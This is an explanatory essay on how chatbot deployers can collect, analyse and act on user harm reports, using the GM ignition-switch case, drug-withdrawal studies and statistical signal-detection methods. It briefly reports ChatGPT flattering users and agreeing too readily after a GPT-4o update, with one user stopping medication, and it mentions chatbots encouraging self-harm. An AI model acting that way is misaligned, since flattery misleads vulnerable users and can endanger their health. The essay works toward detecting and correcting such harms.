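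At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Safety researchers had suggested that ChatGPT nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some staff thought the study behind this idea was too small and not rigorous enough. The company dropped the idea and returned to it only months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered.

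OpenAI now has people who read disturbing conversations, but too few to keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages.

OpenAI has many more people reading users' prompts to improve its models. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that these people read ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. Judging whether someone is in danger is harder than judging whether an answer is good, so OpenAI couldn't simply move these contractors to its safety team. But the difference in numbers suggests that the safety team's size partly reflects the company's priorities.

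Reading a conversation also does no good if nobody acts on it. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack but failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has since said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous or how many dangerous people the company missed.

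A small team can keep urgent reports from waiting long by reading them first. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each day and staff can read 900. After 90 days they have a backlog of 9,000, and if they read reports in order, each new one waits ten days. If 50 of the daily reports are urgent and staff read those first, the urgent ones wait hours at most, while the wait for the others rises only to about ten and a half days. The backlog still grows by 100 a day, and only more staff, better tools or fewer harms will stop that.

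### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, even though it had plenty of staff looking at complaints about the switch. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

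Complaints about stalling began almost as soon as GM put the switch into its first model, the Saturn Ion, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). They continued with the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in 2004. A Cobalt stalled while GM's quality manager was driving it, but he and others considered stalling a matter of convenience, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. Engineers reasoned that a driver could still wrestle the car to the side of the road.

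GM later hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out what had gone wrong. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 hadn't understood that turning the key would disable the airbags.

Because GM had classed the fault as an inconvenience, it weighed each possible repair against its cost. Documents published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) show that staff closed one internal ticket because no solution was an "acceptable business case". In June 2005 they opened an investigation into Cobalt stalls and closed it five days later. GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

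Drivers learned little of this. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes how GM told dealers in February 2005 to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains, but didn't write to the owners. GM left the word "stalling" out of a bulletin later that year because it thought customers might associate the word with a safety problem. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the transcript of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, adds that only customers who had already had a stall and complained would hear of the remedy.

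In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stiffer one but kept the same part number. For years, investigators couldn't understand why older and newer cars had such different accident records when the switch was supposedly identical. If a deployer changed a model without recording a new version, its own analysts would face the same problem.

The complaints also passed from one group to another. Product investigators declined to take up the matter, and an employee in another department then spent about two years gathering information while nothing else happened. People outside GM had connected the airbag failures with the switch as early as 2007. GM knew by the spring of 2012 that it had a safety defect, but it didn't tell the regulator until February 2014, although the rules required it to do so within five days. When GM settled the criminal case in 2015, it had acknowledged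 15 deaths. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a figure of at least 124 deaths.

Not everyone accepts that GM misunderstood the danger. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls and that GM had lost a court case on this question. A congresswoman at the House hearing added that in June 2004 GM had recalled 15,000 other vehicles for stalling. The company as a whole therefore had ample reason to know that stalling was a safety matter, even though individual engineers may not have known.

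The regulator missed the defect too, despite having relevant data of its own, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). A company therefore can't count on an authority to find what its own staff overlook.

A chatbot company could easily repeat GM's mistake with reports it files under "quality" or "personalisation". To avoid this, staff should rate a report's severity by what happened to the person, before anyone estimates the cost of a repair. Someone outside the product team should approve closing any report that mentions an injury. When new information shows that a fault is more dangerous than staff thought, they should reopen all old reports about it, as GM could have done once it knew about the airbags.

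### Replying to people who report

CCDH's researchers filed their 20 reports on 17 September 2025, the day after the test conversations, and chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason each time. They received only one reply, a week later. It didn't indicate which report it was about, address the harmful answers or give any next steps.

This is poor service, but the test can't show how often OpenAI ignores reports. All 20 came from one account and were about two conversations, so OpenAI might have treated them as duplicates and answered them together. The researchers checked the inbox for only two weeks. They also measured only replies, and a company can correct a fault without telling the person who reported it. A better test would use many accounts, different harms and a longer wait, and would check whether the chatbot still gave the same answers afterwards.

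The response can also depend on which form a person chooses. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half as nudity shared without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the others in more than three weeks. The images were of the same kind, so the difference probably came from how X handled the two types of report. American copyright law gives platforms a strong legal reason to act on complaints, and at the time no comparable federal law covered intimate images. The test involved one platform and images of invented people, but it suggests that victims can fail to get an image removed because they chose the form that accurately describes the harm. A deployer should check for this by sending the same test report through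 each of its forms.

A useful reply doesn't need to settle what caused the harm. To the woman with mania, a deployer might write:

> We have read your report about losing sleep and going into hospital. We can't tell whether the chatbot caused your illness. Four other people have described something similar, and we are testing how the chatbot responds in conversations like yours. We will write again by 1 June, even if we have found nothing.

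This reply tells her that somebody understood the report, and the date gives her a reason to complain if nothing happens. The deployer should send the reply only if every sentence is true. If the deployer has decided not to change the product, it should say so and explain why. She can then take her report to a regulator or a journalist.

There is little evidence that replies encourage people to report again. Some health professionals give lack of feedback as a reason for not reporting, but they might not report more often if they got replies.

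A deployer could test whether specific replies make people more willing to report again by sending a random half of its reporters a specific reply and the other half a standard acknowledgement. Few people will have a second harm to report, so it could compare how many in each group answer a follow-up question. It should leave out anyone who is in danger or whose report is serious, since those people need a proper reply.

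### How long corrections take

A company may take years to act on a known harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that companies or regulators had taken off the market, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the medicines it was 15 years or more.

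For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the study could include a drug launched in 2000 only if it was withdrawn within about 14 years. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that when the first report came sooner after launch, the withdrawal didn't follow any more quickly. A better reporting channel may therefore achieve little if the company is slow to decide.

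Negligence doesn't explain all of the delay. The first report of a reaction looks important in hindsight, but at the time it may have been one odd case among thousands. The study also left out drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, and adding a warning is often the right response. Still, companies and regulators didn't always wait for large studies. In 71% of withdrawals, the best evidence they had was case reports or something similar. This share has fallen over time, to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that figure covers only 26 drugs.

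Withdrawing a medicine in one country often left patients elsewhere exposed to it. Of the 462 medicines, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 in only one country. A deployer can correct its chatbot everywhere on the same day, so it would have little excuse for fixing a fault only where a regulator had complained.

With cars and household goods, the company also has to get the product back. By June 2014, four months after GM's first ignition recall, dealers had repaired almost 200,000 of just under 2.6 million cars, or about 8%. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told the House hearing that the company had to rely on registration data to find owners and would welcome a national database. The hearing's chairman, a psychologist, replied that many people don't read their mail and GM should tell owners bluntly that they could have a serious accident.

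The rate for GM's cars will have risen later, but for cheaper products it can stay very low. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission said that consumers had returned about 6% of recalled products or had them repaired. Many of the rest have probably been thrown away, but others will still be in use.

### Rollback, restriction and warning

A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for every user within hours, whether or not they have read a notice. This doesn't undo any harm the old model has already done to people. Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

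The quickest correction is a rollback, in which the deployer restores an earlier version. This works only if the earlier version was sound, and the one OpenAI restored after the GPT-4o episode also had trouble with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*. A rollback also doesn't change what users already believe. If the chatbot has a memory, it may still contain a note that the user has made a great discovery, and the restored model could build on that note. The deployer should check what the faulty version saved and offer users a simple way to delete it.

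If a fault shows up only on certain subjects or with certain users, the deployer can restrict what the chatbot does. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When recent chats showed warning signs of violence, it would also be more cautious about information that could be misused. OpenAI was working to apply the same caution to anyone it predicted was under 18, even without such signs.

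Restrictions like these can make the product less useful to other people. A historian asking about an attack will get a less detailed answer, and an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager will get answers meant for teenagers. The restrictions can also fail to work as intended. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the group, Common Sense Media, found failures in five key areas after extensive testing. The deployer should test a restriction on the conversations that led to it, reworded in many ways, before telling anyone who reported the harm that the problem is fixed.

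Neither measure helps people who have already acted on bad advice. For them the deployer has to send a warning, and it is much better placed to do this than GM was, because its records show which accounts used the faulty version and when. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have written to everyone who had used it:

> In the last week of April, ChatGPT agreed with people too readily. If you made a decision about your health, money or relationships after talking to it that week, please go over it again with someone you trust. If you stopped taking a medicine, speak to a doctor or pharmacist.

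The man who stopped taking his medication might have restarted it after reading this message. The message is general on purpose. A personal one, sent only to people whose conversations looked worrying, would reach fewer people who don't need it, but it would reveal that the deployer had searched their conversations, and a partner might see it first. Some people will ignore any warning, and someone in the middle of a delusion may trust the chatbot more than the company that made it. The chatbot should therefore give the same message if a user asks about the warning. Otherwise, it may tell them the warning was a mistake.

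A message to account holders does not help people who were harmed by the product but don't use it. If a deployer blocks the instruction that produced a fabricated image of a woman, it protects other women, but copies of her image may still be circulating. The deployer could give her a digital fingerprint of the image to send to other platforms, so that they can find copies without her searching for them. Once it has confirmed that the product no longer makes such images, it could tell her that too.

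## Finding patterns in few and biased reports

Before a deployer can correct a fault, someone has to notice that separate reports may describe the same fault. Suppose 20 people write that a chatbot's new model encouraged them to stop taking a medicine. The deployer can't tell whether this happened to 20 people or 2,000, because it doesn't know what share of harmed users report. Drug regulators have the same problem and partly get around it by comparing reports with one another.

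### Comparing shares of reports

The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. For example, a deployer might have 1,000 reports about a new model and 9,000 about older ones.

| | Mention the harm | Mention something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
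| Older models | c = 30 | d = 8,970 | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.33% = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) ≈ 6.1

The two are close whenever the harm is a small part of all reports. To get a 95% interval for the ROR, the analyst works with its logarithm:

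ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.8. Nearly all of its width comes from the two small counts, 20 and 30, so thousands more reports about other subjects would hardly narrow it.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual thresholds. Analysts flag a combination of product and harm if it has at least three reports and either a PRR of at least 2 with a chi-square of at least 4, or an ROR interval wholly above 1. The new model easily meets both criteria, with a chi-square of about 47.

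Chance alone will also produce flags. If a deployer checks 50 kinds of harm in 20 model versions, it makes 1,000 comparisons. Even if no version is worse than any other, about 25 of the ROR intervals will lie entirely above 1, provided the counts are large enough for the formula to work. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat disproportionality as a first screening, and somebody then has to read the reports.

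A PRR of 6 means that the harm makes up six times as large a share of the reports about the new model as of the reports about older models. It doesn't mean that the new model is six times as dangerous. The new model may cause the harm more often, or its users may be more willing to report it, or they may have fewer other problems to report. If the older models cause the harm just as often, and people report it in the same way, the PRR will be about 1 and the analyst will see nothing unusual.

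### Trivial complaints, novelty and publicity

Suppose the deployer moves a button when it launches the new model, and 5,000 people complain about it. The 20 reports of harm are now 20 out of 6,000, or 0.33%, the same share as for the older models. The PRR falls from 6.0 to 1.0, although users are no safer. Pharmacovigilance researchers call this masking. An analyst can correct for it by removing the complaints about the button and recalculating the ratio, but only if the analyst suspects that those complaints are masking a signal.

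A deployer can also divide the number of reports of a harm by the number of users, which gives a rate that unrelated complaints, such as those about a button, don't affect. Drug regulators often lack a reliable count of the people taking a medicine, but a deployer knows how many people used each model. If the new model has 20 reports of the harm from 2 million users and the older ones have 30 from 18 million, the rates are one report per 100,000 users for the new model and one per 600,000 for the older ones.

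Novelty affects how often people report. Reports about some drugs peak in the first 18 months after approval, a pattern known as the Weber effect, though Cutroneo and colleagues caution that it doesn't apply to all drugs. If users of a new chatbot model are twice as likely to report every kind of problem, its reports per user will double while its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) stays the same. A deployer should calculate both measures, since a flood of trivial complaints distorts the PRR and general excitement distorts reports per user. It could also compare the new model's first month with the first months of earlier models.

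People who use a new product may also differ from other people. If a deployer releases a model to paying subscribers first, it will hear from people who probably use the model for more hours a day than others would, so the deployer should compare them with subscribers who used the previous model.

Publicity can affect both measures, because it may encourage reports of one harm and no others. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the adverse reactions reported afterwards. There were 6 reports a month before any news coverage, about 26 a month around the time of three newspaper articles, and 79 a month while television news was running a series of items. Reports of suicidal thoughts,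 which the television items had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect start to feel it or blame the medicine for an ordinary symptom. *The Nocebo Effect* describes an earlier case in New Zealand, which had received 14 reports about the thyroid medicine Eltroxin in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same, the country received more than 1,400 reports in 18 months.

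But report counts can't show how many of these people were mistaken. Some viewers may have had a real problem for months and learned from the news that they could report it. In a chart of monthly reports, a report from James, who recognised his own delusion in a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, would have looked the same as a mistaken one.

In the chatbot example, suppose a television news story about the new model made its harmed users three times as likely to report. Without the story, there would have been about 7 reports instead of 20, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would have been about 2. Analysts should therefore plot the PRR weekly, mark the dates of major news stories, and calculate the PRR separately for reports filed before the first story.

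Web forums may not provide independent confirmation of reports. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* (Karapetiantz, Audeh and colleagues, 2024) found that French forum posts about another thyroid medicine, Levothyrox, rose sharply in August 2017, as did patients' reports to the regulator. If the same news prompts people to post and to report, the two sources will agree whether or not the product is at fault. Automatic searches of forums also return many irrelevant posts. In an earlier study by the same team, reviewers accepted only about a quarter of the 5,149 posts that software had flagged as possible drug reactions.

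### Shrinkage for very small counts

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unstable when there are only one or two reports. Suppose the deployer receives one report of an unusual harm for which it would have expected 0.01 reports, based on all the reports it has received. The observed count is 100 times the expected count, which sounds alarming but is based on one person's report.

Analysts deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence behind it. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses a simple version that adds 0.5 to both counts:

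shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

The expected count is the number of reports about the product times the number of reports of the harm, divided by the total number of reports. For the chatbot in the table, it is 1,000 × 50 / 10,000 = 5. Shrinkage barely changes the chatbot's result, which is well supported, but nearly eliminates the result based on a single report.

| Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunken ratio |
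|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |

The base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio is called the information component, or IC. Analysts usually flag a combination when the lower limit of the IC is above zero. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* gives an approximation for that limit:

lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

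The limits for the three rows are about 1.1, 0.5 and −2.2, so the first two would be flagged and the last would not. With this formula, a flag requires at least three reports, however small the expected count.

The choice of method matters most for the rare harms that a deployer most wants to find. According to the FDA's 2005 guidance for drug companies, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, the PRR and a more elaborate shrinkage method generally flag similar combinations. They can disagree when there are fewer than about 20 reports or the expected count is below 1.

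### Testing while reports keep arriving

A deployer will want to recalculate its ratios every week, but each recalculation is another chance of a false alarm. An analyst who runs a standard test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing only once, after a year, would avoid this increase, but people would continue to be harmed in the meantime.

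Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe tests that an administrator can check after every report. The aim is to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. For a group G, let μ⁰ be its share of everyone who uses the system and μ its share of the people who report. The administrator chooses a factor β and tests two hypotheses:

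H₀: μ < β × μ⁰

H₁: μ > β × μ⁰

If people under 25 are 20% of a chatbot's users and β is 1.75, the test looks for evidence that they send more than 35% of the reports.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. The terms of the bet give the gambler no expected profit if H₀ is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. With 29 groups and a tolerated 10% chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group once its $1 has grown to $290. If H₀ is true for a group, the chance of falsely flagging it is at most 1 in 290, no matter how long the betting goes on, so the chance of any false alarm across all 29 groups is at most 10%.

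This shows only that a group is over-represented among the reports. To draw conclusions about harm, the administrator needs an assumption about reporting. Dai, Gradu and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person is harmed. False reports count too, so ρ can be greater than 1. The administrator assumes that the same ratio within the group, ρ_G, is at most b times the ratio for the whole population.

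The proof takes two steps. By Bayes' rule, the group's over-representation, μ/μ⁰, equals its probability of reporting divided by the population's. Each of those probabilities is a report-to-incidence ratio multiplied by a rate of harm, so

μ/μ⁰ = (ρ_G/ρ) × RR,

where RR is the relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the population's. If μ/μ⁰ is at least β and ρ_G/ρ is at most b, then RR must be at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, which means that the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

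### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

The researchers tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. According to the National Academies, Israel's health ministry began active monitoring for it in February 2021, after health professionals reported cases, and asked all hospitals to report theirs. The ministry also asked American agencies what they had seen. In reply, a US government memo listed 27 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) from a search of VAERS on 23 February.

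The first American signal came from the military. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) describes how, on 17 May, a safety group reviewed military data together with VAERS reports and medical records from several health systems.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Two other tests would have flagged the young men after 34 and 69 reports, but the faster test's false-alarm guarantee is only approximate.

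These are small numbers for a vaccine that millions of people had received, but the researchers knew in hindsight which harm to look for and used only reports that mentioned myocarditis. They acknowledge that an administrator would have needed something like the doctors' early case reports to do the same. The test could then have found who was most affected.

Analysts of vaccine reports also know roughly how many doses people have received and how common myocarditis was before vaccination began. *Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations* used both figures and found that the two conditions were reported more often than the background rate would predict. The reported rate was highest in males aged 12 to 17, at about 6 per 100,000 second doses. Under-reporting can't explain the excess, because including the missing reports would make it larger.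 False reports, duplicates or better diagnosis could explain some of it, so the study called for confirmation by other methods.

Comparing the number of reports with the number of cases expected by coincidence rarely works for common misfortunes. If 2 in 1,000 people have a psychiatric hospital stay in a six-month period, 20,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users would have one by coincidence, and no reporting channel is likely to receive that many reports. The comparison could work for something almost unknown before chatbots, such as quitting a job to free a chatbot believed to be conscious.

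The choice of comparison can also hide a real harm. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* compared the mRNA vaccines with the smallpox vaccine, which doctors already knew could cause myocarditis, and found an ROR of only 0.12 for myocarditis. The condition made up a much smaller share of the reports about mRNA vaccines, but that didn't mean they couldn't cause it. Similarly, a deployer that compares its new model only with an older one that has the same fault will be falsely reassured.

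### Mortgage refusals and the assumption about reporting

The researchers ran a harder test on mortgage records, where they could check their answers. They used the records of about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused in 2019, and counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. They had no complaints system to draw on, so they simulated one in three ways and searched for harm in 115 groups defined by age, race and sex.

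The table gives the average number of reports that the betting test needed before it flagged any group.

| β | Applicants in better financial health report more | Everyone refused reports | Applicants in worse financial health report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups that the test flagged first had been treated worse, with an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98. A stricter standard required more reports. When β rose from 1.2 to 1.8 in the first simulation, the test needed about 26 times as many, and in one of the 100 runs it flagged no group within 40,000 reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which doesn't invalidate the test.

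The method's weak point is b, the limit it assumes on how much a group over-reports relative to the average. The researchers wanted to find groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2, so they set β at 1.8, which allows for a b of up to 1.5. In the three simulations, the group most inclined to over-report had a ratio 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average. With a b of 2.7, a flag at β = 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, so the test could flag groups that suffer less harm than average. The betting test did better than its guarantee, but one of the other tests did not. At β = 1.6, when applicants in worse financial health reported more, that test flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05.

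The researchers consider their assumptions generally reasonable because such extreme groups were unusual. In all three simulations, 95% of groups had a ratio of 1.8 or less. But a deployer can't calculate these ratios for its own users, and it has some reason to expect large gaps, since better-educated patients report drug reactions more often than others.

The test can also miss groups that are harmed more often than average. If a group suffers harm twice as often as average but is half as likely to report it, then μ/μ⁰ = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The group sends exactly its share of the reports, so the test never flags it.

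### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

A deployer could choose b with more confidence if it knew how readily different groups report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate this for problems that many people can see, such as a damaged street tree. The first report proves that the problem exists. Any further reports, before the city deals with it, show how readily people in that neighbourhood report. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate,

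reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time observed after the first reports,

and the average wait for a first report is 1 divided by that rate. Liu and colleagues prove that without the duplicates, nobody could use the reports alone to tell a neighbourhood with few problems from one where few people report them.

Researchers applied a fuller version of the method to reports about New York's street trees. Comparable hazards went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting rates differed by a factor of three between some smaller areas. Residents of areas with higher incomes and more graduates reported hazards faster. The city's parks department was considering several responses, including more inspections in areas where residents report less.

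For AI products, the method suits things many users encounter, such as companion characters that anyone in an app can talk to. Suppose ten harmful English-speaking characters stay online for a total of 50 days after their first reports and receive 25 more reports in that time. The reporting rate is 0.5 a day per character, so the average wait for a first report is two days. Ten harmful Spanish-speaking characters stay online for a total of 100 days after their first reports and receive 10 more, which gives a rate of 0.1 a day and an average wait of ten days. If a harmful character is online for only ten days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.5 × 10), or about 0.7%, in English and e^(−0.1 × 10), or about 37%, in Spanish. The deployer should therefore investigate Spanish-speaking characters after fewer reports, or test more of them itself.

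Most chatbot harms are private, and Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. A man's delusion, for example, is known only to him and a few people close to him, who will probably discuss it before any of them reports it. For these harms, a deployer needs other methods, such as comparing two separately collected lists of cases.

### Grouping written reports

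All of this counting assumes that somebody has sorted the reports by type of harm. A new kind of harm has no category yet, so analysts have to find it in what people wrote. Software can help by turning each report into a list of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then clustering similar reports.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in doctors' comments about an AI scribe, a tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical notes. The doctors worked in a large American hospital system and could comment on each note within the app. From June 2024 to October 2025, 470 of them used the scribe in 50,123 appointments. They left only 467 written comments, fewer than one per 100 appointments, and 415 of the doctors left none.

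The team's first round of clustering produced some clusters unrelated to safety, such as praise and sentence fragments. It also left out 148 comments, some of which clearly described safety problems. The team then removed 77 irrelevant comments and clustered the rest again, which produced clearer groups. The largest, with 72 comments (18.5%), was about medication errors, including wrong doses and poor instructions for changing a dose gradually. Other clusters were about missing details of discussions about surgery and statements attributed to the wrong person.

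The second-largest cluster, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It seemed to reflect one sleep specialist who commented a great deal, rather than a particular weakness of the scribe in sleep medicine. The cluster still appeared when the team limited each doctor to ten comments. One doctor, whose specialty the study doesn't give, had submitted 151 comments, almost a third of the total. A deployer should therefore show the number of different people behind each cluster next to the number of reports. Sixty-seven reports from one person may all be correct, but they are little evidence of how many other people have the same problem.

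Dai, Huang and colleagues point out that doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it, so the study can't give an error rate either. They present the clusters as signs that safety problems exist, and suggest that a feedback form that asks more directly about safety would produce better data.

They also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise the comments. It did reasonably well with comments that the software had already clustered, but less well with the whole unfiltered collection. A summary of main themes is a poor way to find rare harms, because a single unusual report isn't a main theme. Clustering has a similar weakness. The first report of a new harm may resemble no other report and not be placed in any cluster, so staff should read unclustered reports individually.

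When there are few reports, staff can read them all. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that collected 107 comments about another medical AI tool over about three months and linked each one to a record of its investigation. Most outcomes were routine, such as a changed instruction to the model or a request for a new feature. But the team's examples include a case of "cross-patient data contamination" whose cause was unclear. A mix-up between patients in a medical record could lead to the wrong treatment, so deployers should act on a single report of one rather than wait for a cluster.

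### Are the reports too biased to use?

A deployer's managers might ask whether reports with so many sources of error are worth analysing. Studies comparing disproportionality with measured risks have found only weak to moderate correlations. One comparison, described in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, found a significant correlation across 15 pairs of drugs and reactions, but its researchers had chosen pairs that already had good evidence of harm, which may have made the method look better than it is. Published analyses are also often careless. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 of them, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused a reaction or used that evidence to compare the safety of drugs.

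These are good reasons not to use reports to measure risk, but weaker reasons not to use them to decide what to investigate, because starting an investigation takes much less evidence than drawing a conclusion. Cutroneo and colleagues defend disproportionality analysis as a way to find rare, unexpected reactions, as long as somebody also reviews the individual cases. For events that are common anyway, such as heart attacks, they recommend using health records instead.

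A deployer can also check a suspicion more easily than a drug company can. If reports suggest that the new model discourages people from taking medicines, staff can ask the old and new models the same questions a thousand times each and compare the answers, which might take a day. The comparison would show whether the publicity had exposed a real difference between the models, but not how many people had stopped their medication.

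Bias is a more serious problem when a company wants to use its reports to reassure people. A low ratio may mean that a harm is rare, that trivial complaints are masking it, or that the people it affects don't report it. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a statistical signal as evidence of safety. A deployer that publishes a falling number of harm reports as proof of improvement should expect sceptics to ask whether its reporting form has become harder to find.

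### When one report is enough

According to the FDA, a single well-documented case can be a signal, particularly if the problem returns when the patient takes the drug again (a positive rechallenge) or if the event almost never happens without the drug. Coincidence is unlikely to explain either kind of case, so there is little need to wait for a second one.

Drug regulators pay special attention to certain reactions that are rare, serious and usually due to a drug, which they call designated medical events. One is torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A deployer could draw up a similar list of events that always lead to an investigation, such as:

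- the chatbot encouraged someone to kill themselves or attack another person
- it produced a sexual image of a real person, or sexual content involving a child
- it showed one user's private information to another
- it told someone to stop an essential medicine or take a dangerous dose.

For these events, the deployer doesn't first have to establish that the chatbot caused an injury, because the behaviour itself is unacceptable and the transcript can show whether it happened. Experts may disagree for years about how much a chatbot's encouragement contributed to a man's suicide, but the deployer can still see what the chatbot wrote and stop it from writing that to anyone else.

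The deployer can also try a kind of rechallenge, without putting anyone at risk, by running the same conversation through the same model version many times. If the dangerous answer comes back in 1 of every 500 attempts and users have 10,000 similar conversations a day, the deployer should expect about 20 such answers daily, even if it has received only one report. If the answer never comes back in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330 by the rule of three, or 30 answers a day. A failed replay is a poor reason to close the case, especially if the original conversation depended on the user's stored memories and the test left them out.

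One report can justify a temporary restriction while the deployer investigates, if the possible harm is severe and the restriction has little effect on other users. Blocking one companion character for a week needs less evidence than withdrawing a model that millions of people rely on. For a less serious or less specific report, such as a user who felt low after a long conversation, the deployer should usually wait for a pattern.

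Staff can apply a single-case rule only if they see the case in time. Every week, FDA reviewers screen new individual reports about products approved in the past three years, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A chatbot can reach millions of users on its first day, so weekly screening would be too slow.

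## Who runs the channel and what the law requires

A company that collects harm reports also collects evidence against itself. If 20 people write that a chatbot told them to stop taking a medicine, their reports help the deployer find the fault but also show when the deployer learned of it. British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting relies partly on the claim that OpenAI had flagged the conversations. The province couldn't have made that claim if OpenAI had never looked for such conversations.

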